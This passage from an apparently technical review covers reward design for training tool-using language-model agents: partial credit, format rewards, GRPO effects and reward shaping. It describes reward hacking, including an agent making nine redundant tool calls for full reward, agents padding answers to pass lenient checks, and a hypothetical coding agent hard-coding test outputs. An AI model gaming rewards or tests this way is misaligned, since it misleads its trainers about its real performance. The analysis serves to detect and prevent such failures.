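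$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{right answer, right format} \\ 1 - \lambda_f & \text{right answer, wrong format} \\ \lambda_f & \text{wrong answer, right format} \\ 0 & \text{wrong answer, wrong format} \end{cases}$$

They compared it with a reward for exact match alone, using $\lambda_f = 0.4$ for the 7B models and 0.2 for the others. "Base" models have had only general pretraining, while "instruct" models have also learned to follow instructions. The table gives average exact match over seven question sets, in percent, without and with the format reward:

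| Model | PPO, without | PPO, with | GRPO, without | GRPO, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 30.3 | 38.9 | 31.2 | 38.2 |
| 3B instruct | 32.5 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 31.9 |
| 7B base | 43.1 | 43.4 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| 7B instruct | 38.5 | 37.0 | 39.6 | 37.8 |
| 14B base | 47.9 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 49.1 |
| 14B instruct | 43.3 | 45.6 | 44.6 | 47.1 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the format reward consistently helps, particularly for base models. The claim mostly holds for base models, since five of the six improved, three of them by seven points or more. But only half of the instruct models improved. This difference fits their explanation that base models struggle to call the search engine in the required way, so rewarding the format teaches them a skill they need.

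They also varied the weight $\lambda_f$ for the 7B base model under PPO. Larger weights made the training reward converge faster. A very small weight had little effect on the final agent, while a very large one made it worse, which they attribute to overfitting to the format.

The reward curve can be misleading because the format weight $\lambda_f$ changes the reward's scale. If an agent always uses the right format and answers correctly with probability $p$, its average reward is $\lambda_f + (1-\lambda_f)p$. At 30% correct, the average is 0.44 with a weight of 0.2 and 0.86 with a weight of 0.8. A large weight also leaves less reward for correctness. At 0.8, a well-formatted right answer earns only 0.2 more than a well-formatted wrong one. Under GRPO, this smaller gap would stop mattering once every rollout in a group had the right format, because dividing by the group's standard deviation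 would cancel the change in scale.

Jin and colleagues then added 0.1 to the reward for a well-formatted wrong answer if the retrieved passages contained the reference answer. They wanted to teach the agent to write better queries even when it answered wrongly. Average exact match fell in three of four settings: from 38.9% to 34.0% for the 3B base model under PPO, from 43.4% to 41.9% for the 7B base model under PPO, and from 42.0% to 41.0% for the 7B model under GRPO. It rose by 0.3 points in the fourth.

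Larger retrieval rewards made the final agent worse, but this hardly showed in the training curves. The researchers conclude that rewarding the final answer already encourages good queries. Another possible reason is that an agent can earn the extra reward by retrieving more text, since a short reference answer, such as a year, may appear in a passage by chance. Apart from the fall of almost five points at 3B, the differences are small enough that a second run might change them.

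### A reward that counts tool calls

In a 2026 guide to multi-turn training on its SageMaker AI service, Amazon warns that rewarding tool calls teaches an agent to make as many as it can. Penalising long episodes, on the other hand, teaches the agent to answer before it has the information it needs.

In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of the first problem. They trained small Qwen models with GRPO in imitations of Jira, a ticket tracker, and Confluence, a tool for internal web pages. A program scored each rollout from its list of tool calls. In the ticket-transition scenario, the agent had to move a ticket to a new state, such as "resolved". Each tool call earned 0.25, up to a maximum of 1, with no penalty for unnecessary calls. In one rollout, the agent called the transition tool nine times and received the maximum reward.

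The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 1.00 on this scenario before any training, so the reward had no room to rise. Vissa and colleagues kept the result for transparency but based no claims on it. In the other four scenarios, where the reward checked individual arguments and penalised some unwanted calls, training raised the average:

| Scenario | 4B model before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
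| Create a Confluence page | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Label a Confluence page | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Create a Jira sub-task | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Create a sub-task and a page | 0.92 | 1.00 |

These figures show that the reward rose, but they are weak evidence that the agents did the tasks better. Each scenario had only 6 to 12 prompts, and Vissa and colleagues scored the agents with the training reward and did not test them on a separate set of tasks. The published rollouts are more reassuring. Early in training, one agent sent a badly structured request to create a sub-task and then tried five more times. A later agent read the parent ticket and page, then created one sub-task and one page with the right fields.

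Even so, a rollout can earn a reward of 1.00 despite mistakes that would matter in a real project. In the scenario that combines both products, the positive components add up to 1.35, and the program caps the result at 1. An agent could skip both final checks, losing 0.10, and create the same sub-task twice, losing 0.15. If it lost no other credit because of the duplicate, it would still have 1.10 before the cap and receive full marks.

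### Lenient matching

An agent can also raise its reward by exploiting a lenient answer check. In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained search agents using a language model that imitated a search engine. In preliminary experiments with what they call an exact-match reward, the agents wrote very long answers. The researchers interpret this as an attempt to include the correct answer.

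That explanation fits a containment check, which also led to long answers in Song and colleagues' experiment, so the preliminary reward may have worked that way. The explanation doesn't fit exact match as Sun and colleagues define it for their tests, because a long answer would almost always score zero. They don't report how long the answers were or how accuracy changed.

They switched to token-F1, which reduces the incentive to list candidates but doesn't remove it. Suppose an agent has narrowed the answer to $k$ equally likely names, each two words long and with no words in common. The expected rewards are:

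| Check | Name one candidate | List all $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | $1/k$ | 0 |
| Token-F1 | $1/k$ | $2/(k+1)$ |
| Containment | $1/k$ | 1 |

With two candidates, naming one earns 0.5 on average under token-F1, while listing both earns 0.67. Listing every candidate scores higher than naming one whenever there is more than one candidate, but it reduces exact match to zero. The agents don't seem to have learned to do this. Sun and colleagues' 7B base model, trained on token-F1, averaged 40.9% exact match over seven question sets, which would be impossible if it usually listed several names.

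Amazon reports a case in which the training reward rose while the benchmark score fell. The task came from SOP-Bench, where agents follow a company's written procedures and return several fields of data. The benchmark reads only answers placed inside a particular tag, but the reward also accepted a different tag, and during training the model stopped using the one the benchmark required. The change of tag could account for the entire fall in the score, so the model may have been filling in the fields as well as before. However, a customer's software would have the same difficulty reading its answers.

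### Strictness can't repair a wrong check

Combining the fields more strictly would not have prevented this. With the same faulty check, an all-or-nothing reward would still give 1 to an answer with every field right but the wrong tag, and the benchmark would still give it 0.

A faulty check can also reject correct work. In the ticket-transition reward of Vissa and colleagues, the reward code compared an identification number stored as an integer with the model's version, which the software's rules require to be text. The 1.7-billion-parameter model followed the rules and missed a bonus that the 4-billion-parameter model received. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the smaller model would have received zero for a correct action because of the same bug.

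In another SOP-Bench run, Amazon's example answer used the wrong tag and omitted a field that the reference data required. The training reward stopped rising at about 3.7 out of 5, and the trained model completed fewer benchmark tasks than the untrained one. If the reward had required every field, an agent that followed the example would never have earned any reward. After the team corrected the example and removed the field the agent could not answer, training raised the task success rate by 13% and accuracy on individual fields by about 16%.

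Unit tests can fail in the same way. Suppose a coding agent can see ten tests and writes a program that stores the ten expected outputs. The program passes every test and earns the full reward, whether average or all-or-nothing, without solving the task. Strictness can still affect how easily an agent learns this trick, because the average reward gives credit for the first stored output, while the all-or-nothing reward gives none until all ten tests pass. But once the agent has learned to store all ten outputs, only a better check can stop it, such as one with inputs the agent has never seen.

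Language-model judges also make mistakes that vary between attempts. Suppose a judge checks $n$ requirements independently, rejects a met requirement with probability $e$, and accepts an unmet one with probability $a$. If the reward is 1 only when the judge accepts all of them, then

$$P(\text{perfect result earns 1}) = (1-e)^n \qquad P(\text{one miss earns 1}) = a(1-e)^{n-1}$$

Even with a false-rejection rate of only 5%, a perfect result with seven requirements would earn the reward just 70% of the time.

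The smaller judge that Dash and colleagues measured was much less accurate. At its error rates for single items, a response that meets all seven items on a checklist would earn the all-or-nothing reward 39% of the time, and a response that misses one would earn it 13% of the time. That 26-point gap is still nearly twice the gap between correct and failed responses when the same judge gave one verdict on the whole response. Much of the checklist's advantage in their experiment may therefore come from judging items separately, even before the scores are averaged.

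Random errors of this kind partly cancel out over many rollouts, but consistent errors, such as accepting the wrong tag, do not, and the agent can learn to rely on them. Consistent false rejections can also teach an agent to avoid acceptable answers. For example, WebShop's automatic check missed synonyms that people accepted, so an agent trained on it could learn to prefer products described in the annotators' exact words.

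### Detecting the difference

Amazon recommends building a separate test before designing the reward. For SOP-Bench, its team tested each model on tasks held out from training and counted a task as a success only if every field matched. The team also advises testing the untrained model and a stronger reference model first, to see the starting point and what good performance looks like.

Testing an agent on new tasks isn't enough to expose a faulty reward function if the same function scores them. The evaluation tool in Amazon's service uses the agent's own reward function by default. It can report the share of rollouts with a perfect reward, but a faulty check would inflate that figure too. Amazon therefore suggests scoring the same rollouts again with an independent, stricter program. Elsewhere, its guide treats a rising training reward with a flat validation reward as evidence of reward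 hacking, but if the same function produces both rewards, this pattern is better evidence that the agent has overfitted to the training tasks.

Amazon also advises using the same scoring rule for training and testing by default, and adding partial credit only when too many groups give no signal or learning is too slow. Sharing a rule removes one reason for the training and test scores to diverge, but comparing them then can't reveal an error in the rule itself. Someone has to read a sample of the rollouts to find problems such as nine identical calls to close one ticket, which are obvious in a log even when the score is perfect.

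A breakdown by requirement shows which parts of the task account for a rise in the reward. In WebShop, the fall in correct options was hidden in the overall score but visible when options were measured separately. Recording how often the agent finishes also helps, because an agent that finishes most tasks but gets them wrong may need a different reward, while one that often runs out of steps may need a higher step limit.

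Another useful control is a run that rewards only correct format, with the same starting model and number of updates as the main run. If end-to-end success rises as much as in the main run, the agent probably gained little from the credit for content. A smaller rise would still help show how much of the gain came from format. For Jin and colleagues' 3B base model, adding a format reward raised exact match by 8.6 points under PPO. A format-only run could have shown how much the model gained just from learning to call the search engine and mark its answer.

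A trainer needs a large test set to tell whether the success rate stayed flat or fell slightly. With 500 tasks and a success rate near 29%, as in WebShop, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two agents is about 5.6 points if their results are independent. Reducing it to two points would take about 4,000 tasks, or fewer if both agents attempt the same tasks and tend to succeed on the same ones. The trainer also needs repeated training runs. In the 0.8-billion-parameter search study, the run with the highest training reward on one seed had the lowest peak exact-match rate, and a single run isn't enough to tell whether that would happen again.

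## Designs that combine partial credit with full correctness

A trainer can limit partial credit to certain conditions, parts of the task or stages of training. The aim is to give an agent that rarely succeeds something to learn from, without encouraging it to settle for partly correct results once it can do better.

### Paying for quality only after correctness

Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ChatShopBuddy*, trained an agent that gives shopping advice in text and product cards, for example when a buyer wants a gift for a partner's parents. They wanted to prevent a well-written answer with false product details from earning a high score. Their reward therefore begins with three pass-or-fail checks: the products must suit the request, the text must address it, and the descriptions must match the real products. A response that fails any check earns 0. A response that passes all three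 earns

$$R = 1 + 0.5\,q^5 + 0.05\,u$$

Here $q$ is a judge model's score from 0 to 1 for structure and depth, and $u$ is its score for tool use, which counts only if $q$ is at least 0.7. Because of the fifth power, most of the bonus goes to very good answers. Raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.07, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.21. The researchers chose this shape to keep the agent from settling for answers that barely pass.

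They started from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained it to imitate 480 annotated rollouts, and then used reinforcement learning. The test had 120 requests, with four attempts at each:

| Training | Passed all checks (%) | Passed on all four attempts (%) | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 60.40 | 18.30 | 0.480 |
| SFT, then RL with the full reward | 75.22 | 34.20 | 0.633 |
| Same, without the hierarchical reward | 66.45 | 26.90 | 0.645 |
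| Same, without the tool-use term | 66.05 | 19.20 | 0.633 |

Without the hierarchical reward, the agent wrote slightly better answers but passed the basic checks less often, which is the failure a gate should prevent. However, removing the tool-use term, which has a weight of only 0.05, lowered the pass rate just as much. This may be because the training method divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small terms when all responses in a group pass with similar quality. The drop may also be random variation, since separate training runs differ by several points. The test used the same grading scheme as the reward, so it can't reveal errors in the checks.

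A gate stops being useful when almost no attempts pass it. The untrained Qwen3 model passed all three checks only 12.7% of the time, and SFT had raised that to 60.4% before reinforcement learning began. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two coding models, describes a gate that rejected too many attempts. Without specific training in following instructions, the agent earned zero on over half of its tasks because it broke rules in the system message, before its code was checked. Poolside added examples of following such rules to the SFT data.

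The size of the reward increase for passing the gate also matters. The larger it is, the more the agent learns to pass the checks before improving quality. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a solution that passes all eight validity checks earns an accuracy reward between 0.3 and 1, with lower-cost solutions earning more. Suppose a group contains one invalid solution, one barely acceptable one and one excellent one. Under this rule they earn 0, 0.3 and 1, so the barely acceptable solution is below the mean of 0.43 and training discourages it. Under Cheng and colleagues' rule, leaving out tool use, the equivalent responses earn 0, 1 and 1.5, so the middle one is above the mean of 0.83 and training encourages it.

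*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a failed rollout a capped partial reward based on how closely its code resembles the code in the group's successful rollouts. This separates near misses from worse attempts, but if every rollout in the group fails, none earns partial credit and the group provides no training signal. The method could also undervalue a failed attempt that took a sound but unusual approach.

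### Weighting partial credit by difficulty

In *Shop-R1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate shoppers. The model must predict a real customer's next action (clicking something, typing a query or closing the browser) from the pages the customer has seen and the actions taken so far. Success means matching the customer's action, whether or not the customer bought the right product.

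Closing the browser is the easiest action to predict because it needs no further details. The researchers wanted to stop the model from choosing it all the time, so they multiplied the reward for a correct button name or query by 1,000. The text earns this reward only if it is similar enough to the original. Including 0.5 for valid format, a prediction earns:

| Customer's real action | Right type of action, wrong text | Everything right |
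|---|---|---|
| Close the browser | – | 0.8 |
| Click | 1.0 | 1,001 |
| Type and submit | 1.0 | 1,001.1 |

Under GRPO, the factor of 1,000 in this weighting matters only within a group of rollouts, because GRPO rescales each group separately. All rollouts in a group predict the same customer's next action, so if one in eight is right, its advantage is about the same whether the action was an easy one worth 0.8 or a hard one worth 1,001. Within a group, once one rollout has the right text, the others' credit for the right type of action becomes negligible, and the reward is almost all-or-nothing. Partial credit therefore counts mainly in groups where no rollout has the right text.

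The full Shop-R1 reward improved exact accuracy, but its weighted action reward appears to account for little of the gain. A 3-billion-parameter model predicted the exact action 16.76% of the time after SFT, 16.55% after further training with a 0/1 reward, and 27.72% with the full reward, which also rewards valid format and the model's confidence in its reasoning. When the researchers kept those two terms and changed only the action reward to 0/1, exact accuracy was 27.04%. When they kept partial credit but removed the factor of 1,000, it was 27.83%.

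The three versions differed much more on action-type F1, which is low when a model keeps predicting the same type. F1 was 31.28% with the full reward, 12.11% with the 0/1 action reward and 11.70% without the factor. The researchers found that the agents in the last two versions had mostly learned to close the browser.

The accuracy figures for each action imply that about 27% of the test actions were closing the browser, so a model that always predicted this would score nearly as much as the full method. About 80% of the full method's gain over SFT came from this one action, where accuracy rose from 49.8% to 81.8%. Accuracy on clicks rose only from 4.9% to 7.4%. Weighted partial credit kept the 3-billion-parameter model trying different actions but barely improved exact accuracy. A 0.5-billion-parameter model drifted towards closing the browser even with the full reward. It got 97% of the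 browser-closing cases right and matched the larger model's overall score of 27.72%.

### Credit for one subtask at a time

In a long task, an agent may almost never earn a strict reward for the whole result. If it completes each of 20 steps 80% of the time, independently, it completes the whole task about 1% of the time. In 91% of groups of eight rollouts, none would succeed, so comparing their rewards would give no learning signal. With a separate reward for each step, all eight rollouts would get the same reward for a given step in only about 17% of groups.

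*WEFT* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives each subtask an all-or-nothing reward of 1 if the agent completes it and 0 if it fails. The training tasks combine a median of 20 subtasks that use different software tools, and a program checks each subtask using the tools' outputs and the changes in their data. For each subtask, the system makes several identical copies of the current state, and the agent makes one attempt in each. GRPO compares these attempts only with each other and trains the agent only on the tokens it wrote in them. The system then continues from a randomly chosen successful attempt, or from a failed one if none succeeded.

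This prevents a good rollout from reinforcing a bad step within it. The researchers also remove positive credit from turns with malformed tool calls or pointless repetition, even if the attempt succeeded. They compared the method with ordinary GRPO, which gave every turn an advantage based on the average share of checks passed in the whole rollout. Both versions used the same SFT model, tasks, checks and rule for removing credit. The table gives scores in percent on three benchmarks for tool-using agents:

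| Model | Training | BFCL | τ²-Bench | Claw-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | SFT only | 52.02 | 59.73 | 31.19 |
| | Whole-rollout average | 52.25 | 56.56 | 34.92 |
| | One subtask at a time | 52.28 | 62.25 | 35.78 |
| 14B | SFT only | 59.69 | 64.04 | 35.23 |
| | Whole-rollout average | 60.47 | 63.20 | 41.64 |
| | One subtask at a time | 62.21 | 67.63 | 43.77 |

Credit per subtask did better than whole-rollout credit in all six comparisons, though the 8B models scored nearly the same on BFCL. The difference was clearest on τ²-Bench, where both models were slightly worse after whole-rollout training than after SFT. Mao and colleagues attribute the advantage to giving each segment credit for its own outcome. But their method also starts most later subtasks from successful earlier work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strictness.

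The method needs subtasks that a program can check separately and an environment that can return to an earlier state. It can also miss conflicts between subtasks. For example, an agent that must buy a jacket and then shoes from a shared budget may pass the first check but leave too little money for the shoes. The update for the jacket won't reflect this.

Another design gives credit only up to the first failure. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) divides hard problems into ordered parts and changes a result of (1, 1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 0, 0), so a model can't earn credit for a later part without solving the earlier ones. This makes sense when each part depends on the previous one. In the jacket example, it would discard real progress, because choosing the right size doesn't depend on choosing the right colour.

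### Tightening the reward during training

A trainer can also start with partial credit and remove it as the agent improves. Zhu and colleagues designed such a schedule for their travel-planning agent. It begins with their dense reward, moves to the category reward and ends with the final-pass reward, which gives credit only for complete plans.

Choosing when to switch to the strict reward is difficult. If the agent still completes very few tasks when the strict stage begins, most groups will give no signal. Switching late risks losing fully correct responses, which would leave the strict reward with nothing to reinforce. In Shang and colleagues' two-constraint experiment, partial credit sometimes taught the model only the easier constraint. It therefore seems safer to switch when the measured success rate reaches a chosen level than after a fixed number of updates.

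To show that a reward schedule helps, an experiment has to compare it with fixed rewards. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses TravelPlanner to compare a dense reward, a partly sparse reward, a reward for success alone, and a schedule that moves from dense to sparse. All the runs use the same training data, base models and settings. The schedule needs both the success reward and the dense reward as controls, because beating the first would show that early partial credit is useful, and beating the second would show that removing it later is useful too.

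Changing a reward during training can cause problems. Qian and colleagues varied the scale of their tool-calling reward, but not its strictness. Changing the scale suddenly halfway through training lowered performance compared with the fixed reward, while changing it gradually could improve performance. GRPO cancels any change in the scale of the whole reward, so the effect presumably came from a change in the balance between the reward's parts.

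*From Sparse to Dense* (2025) tried the opposite order, training simulated warehouse agents, which weren't language models, first on a sparse reward and then on a denser one. With five trials per condition, one of three schedules did best at both levels of difficulty. Another left the agents still unable to deliver shelves after four million steps, so the timing of the change can determine whether agents learn the task at all.

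### Potential-based shaping

Trainers often add small rewards for progress during a task, which is called reward shaping. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of shaping never changes which policy is best. It assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays for the change in potential at every step:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $s'$ is the state it leads to, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. Over a rollout of $T$ steps, the shaping rewards add up to

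$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state between the first and the last is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so it cancels. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) writes out this cancellation in full for a robot's reward. If the potential is zero once the task ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent can't affect its starting state.

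For the jacket, let $\gamma = 1$ and let the potential be the share of the seven requirements that the current product and chosen options meet. Opening the right listing meets the four attributes and the price cap, so the agent receives a shaping reward of 5/7. Choosing blue and then medium adds 1/7 each. Buying the jacket ends the task and returns the potential to zero, which gives a shaping reward of $-1$. The shaping rewards add up to zero, so the agent keeps only the reward for the purchase itself. If it had bought the jacket without choosing any options, it would have gained 5/7 and then lost it, whereas ordinary partial credit would have let it keep the 5/7.

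*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also states the converse of the theorem. Without further assumptions about the task, potential-based terms are the only added rewards of this kind that are sure to preserve the best policies, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that potential-based shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states. All policies therefore keep their order, so the shaped reward is unhackable as Skalse and colleagues defined the term.

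The theorem covers only which policy is best, not how quickly training finds it or what the agent learns on the way. A well-chosen potential can guide an agent towards its first success, but a poor one can mislead it for a long time. If training ends early, the agent may still be far from the best policy.

Potential-based shaping has no effect in standard GRPO if the potential ends at zero. All rollouts in a group begin from the same state, so the shaping adds the same constant to each total reward, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Shaping can help only if the trainer gives separate credit to individual steps. *PGPO* (2026) does this by estimating potentials from groups of rollouts that share a state and turning the differences in potential between steps into advantages. These estimates can change as the agent learns, whereas the classical theorem assumes a fixed potential.

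If the potential doesn't end at zero, a bonus remains. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), the terms for intermediate sentences cancel and leave a bonus for the quality of reasoning in the final response. That bonus differs between rollouts, so GRPO can learn from it, but the cancellation alone no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

Many progress rewards don't follow the formula. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus paid at every step can favour longer rollouts, and that even a one-time bonus can change which behaviour scores higher. For example, if finding a suitable listing earns 0.3 and a correct purchase earns 1, an agent that always finds a suitable listing but completes half its purchases averages 0.8. An agent that uses another route, never collects the bonus and completes 70% of its purchases averages only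 0.7, so the reward favours the first agent even though the second completes more tasks.

*ELLA* (2021) avoids part of this problem by subtracting the bonuses when the agent succeeds. A successful rollout then earns the same as it would have without them, while a failed one keeps its bonuses. The method keeps the bonuses small enough that no failure outscores a success by the best policy. But this limit applies only to single rollouts, so an agent that succeeds less often can still have a higher average reward. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure can keep 0.1. An agent that succeeds 48% of the time and keeps 0.1 from every failure averages 0.532, more than the 0.5 averaged by an agent that succeeds half the time and earns nothing when it fails.

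### What developers chose in practice

Some recent training recipes use an almost all-or-nothing reward and add small penalties for bad habits. Poolside trained its Laguna models on coding, command-line and mathematics tasks. The only positive reward is 1 for passing the task's final check, which for most coding tasks is the project's own unit tests. The other rules are:

- A malformed tool call earns −0.1, applied only to the last turn so that it doesn't overwhelm the main reward.
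- Stopping before a minimum number of tool calls also earns −0.1, to discourage the agent from giving up before it has checked its work.
- Running out of time or steps earns 0.
- Each step that causes a tool error loses 0.05, and the penalty applies only to the tokens of that step.

Small penalties can still dominate the update when no rollout succeeds. Suppose three rollouts earn 0 and a fourth earns −0.1 for stopping early. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives the fourth an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had failed and the other three had succeeded. Poolside's method compares each rollout with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage is only −0.1.

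How well the strict reward worked also depended on how Poolside prepared the models and chose the tasks. Poolside trained the models on many agent rollouts before reinforcement learning, removed tasks that the starting model always or never solved, and sampled harder tasks more often. Without these steps, the same reward might have produced far more groups in which every rollout earned the same reward, leaving the model nothing to learn from.

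Zhu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, trained an agent to plan how to make a molecule from chemicals that are available to buy. A plan with one unavailable ingredient can't be carried out, and their reward gives no partial credit for it:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \delta_N - \delta_D + p & \text{if the route is complete} \\ -1.5 & \text{if the agent never made a valid tool call} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

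The penalty $\delta_N$ applies when the agent makes more than 20 calls to a model that suggests reactions, and $\delta_D$ applies to routes more than 20 reactions deep. Each is at most 0.3. The term $p$ subtracts 0.05 for each turn with a tool error or no valid call. The efficiency penalties $\delta_N$ and $\delta_D$ can together remove at most 0.6, which is 30% of the gap between a perfect route and an incomplete one. It would be 60% if incomplete routes earned 0 instead of −1. The lower reward of −1.5 also means the agent can learn to use its tools from a group without any complete route.

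These recipes show what developers chose, but not that their choices worked better than partial credit. RetroAgent had the highest single-attempt success rate in both of its tests, but it also differed from the other methods in its tools and search procedure. Poolside compared several training algorithms before choosing one, but that comparison doesn't test the reward. Evidence on how to design penalties is also limited. With all other settings fixed, *ToolSciVer* (2026) found that graded penalties for tool errors produced smoother training curves than sparse ones. Smoother curves make training easier to manage, but they don't show that the agent completes more tasks.

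Vissa and colleagues tuned each partial-credit reward for their office-software agents by hand. They used trial runs to look for a signal too weak to learn from, reward hacking, or an early plateau on a partial solution. Doing this for hundreds of functions would take a lot of work, so they suggest generating much of each reward automatically from the software's specification, which lists the required fields and their permitted types. A designer would then only need to set the bonuses for the overall structure.
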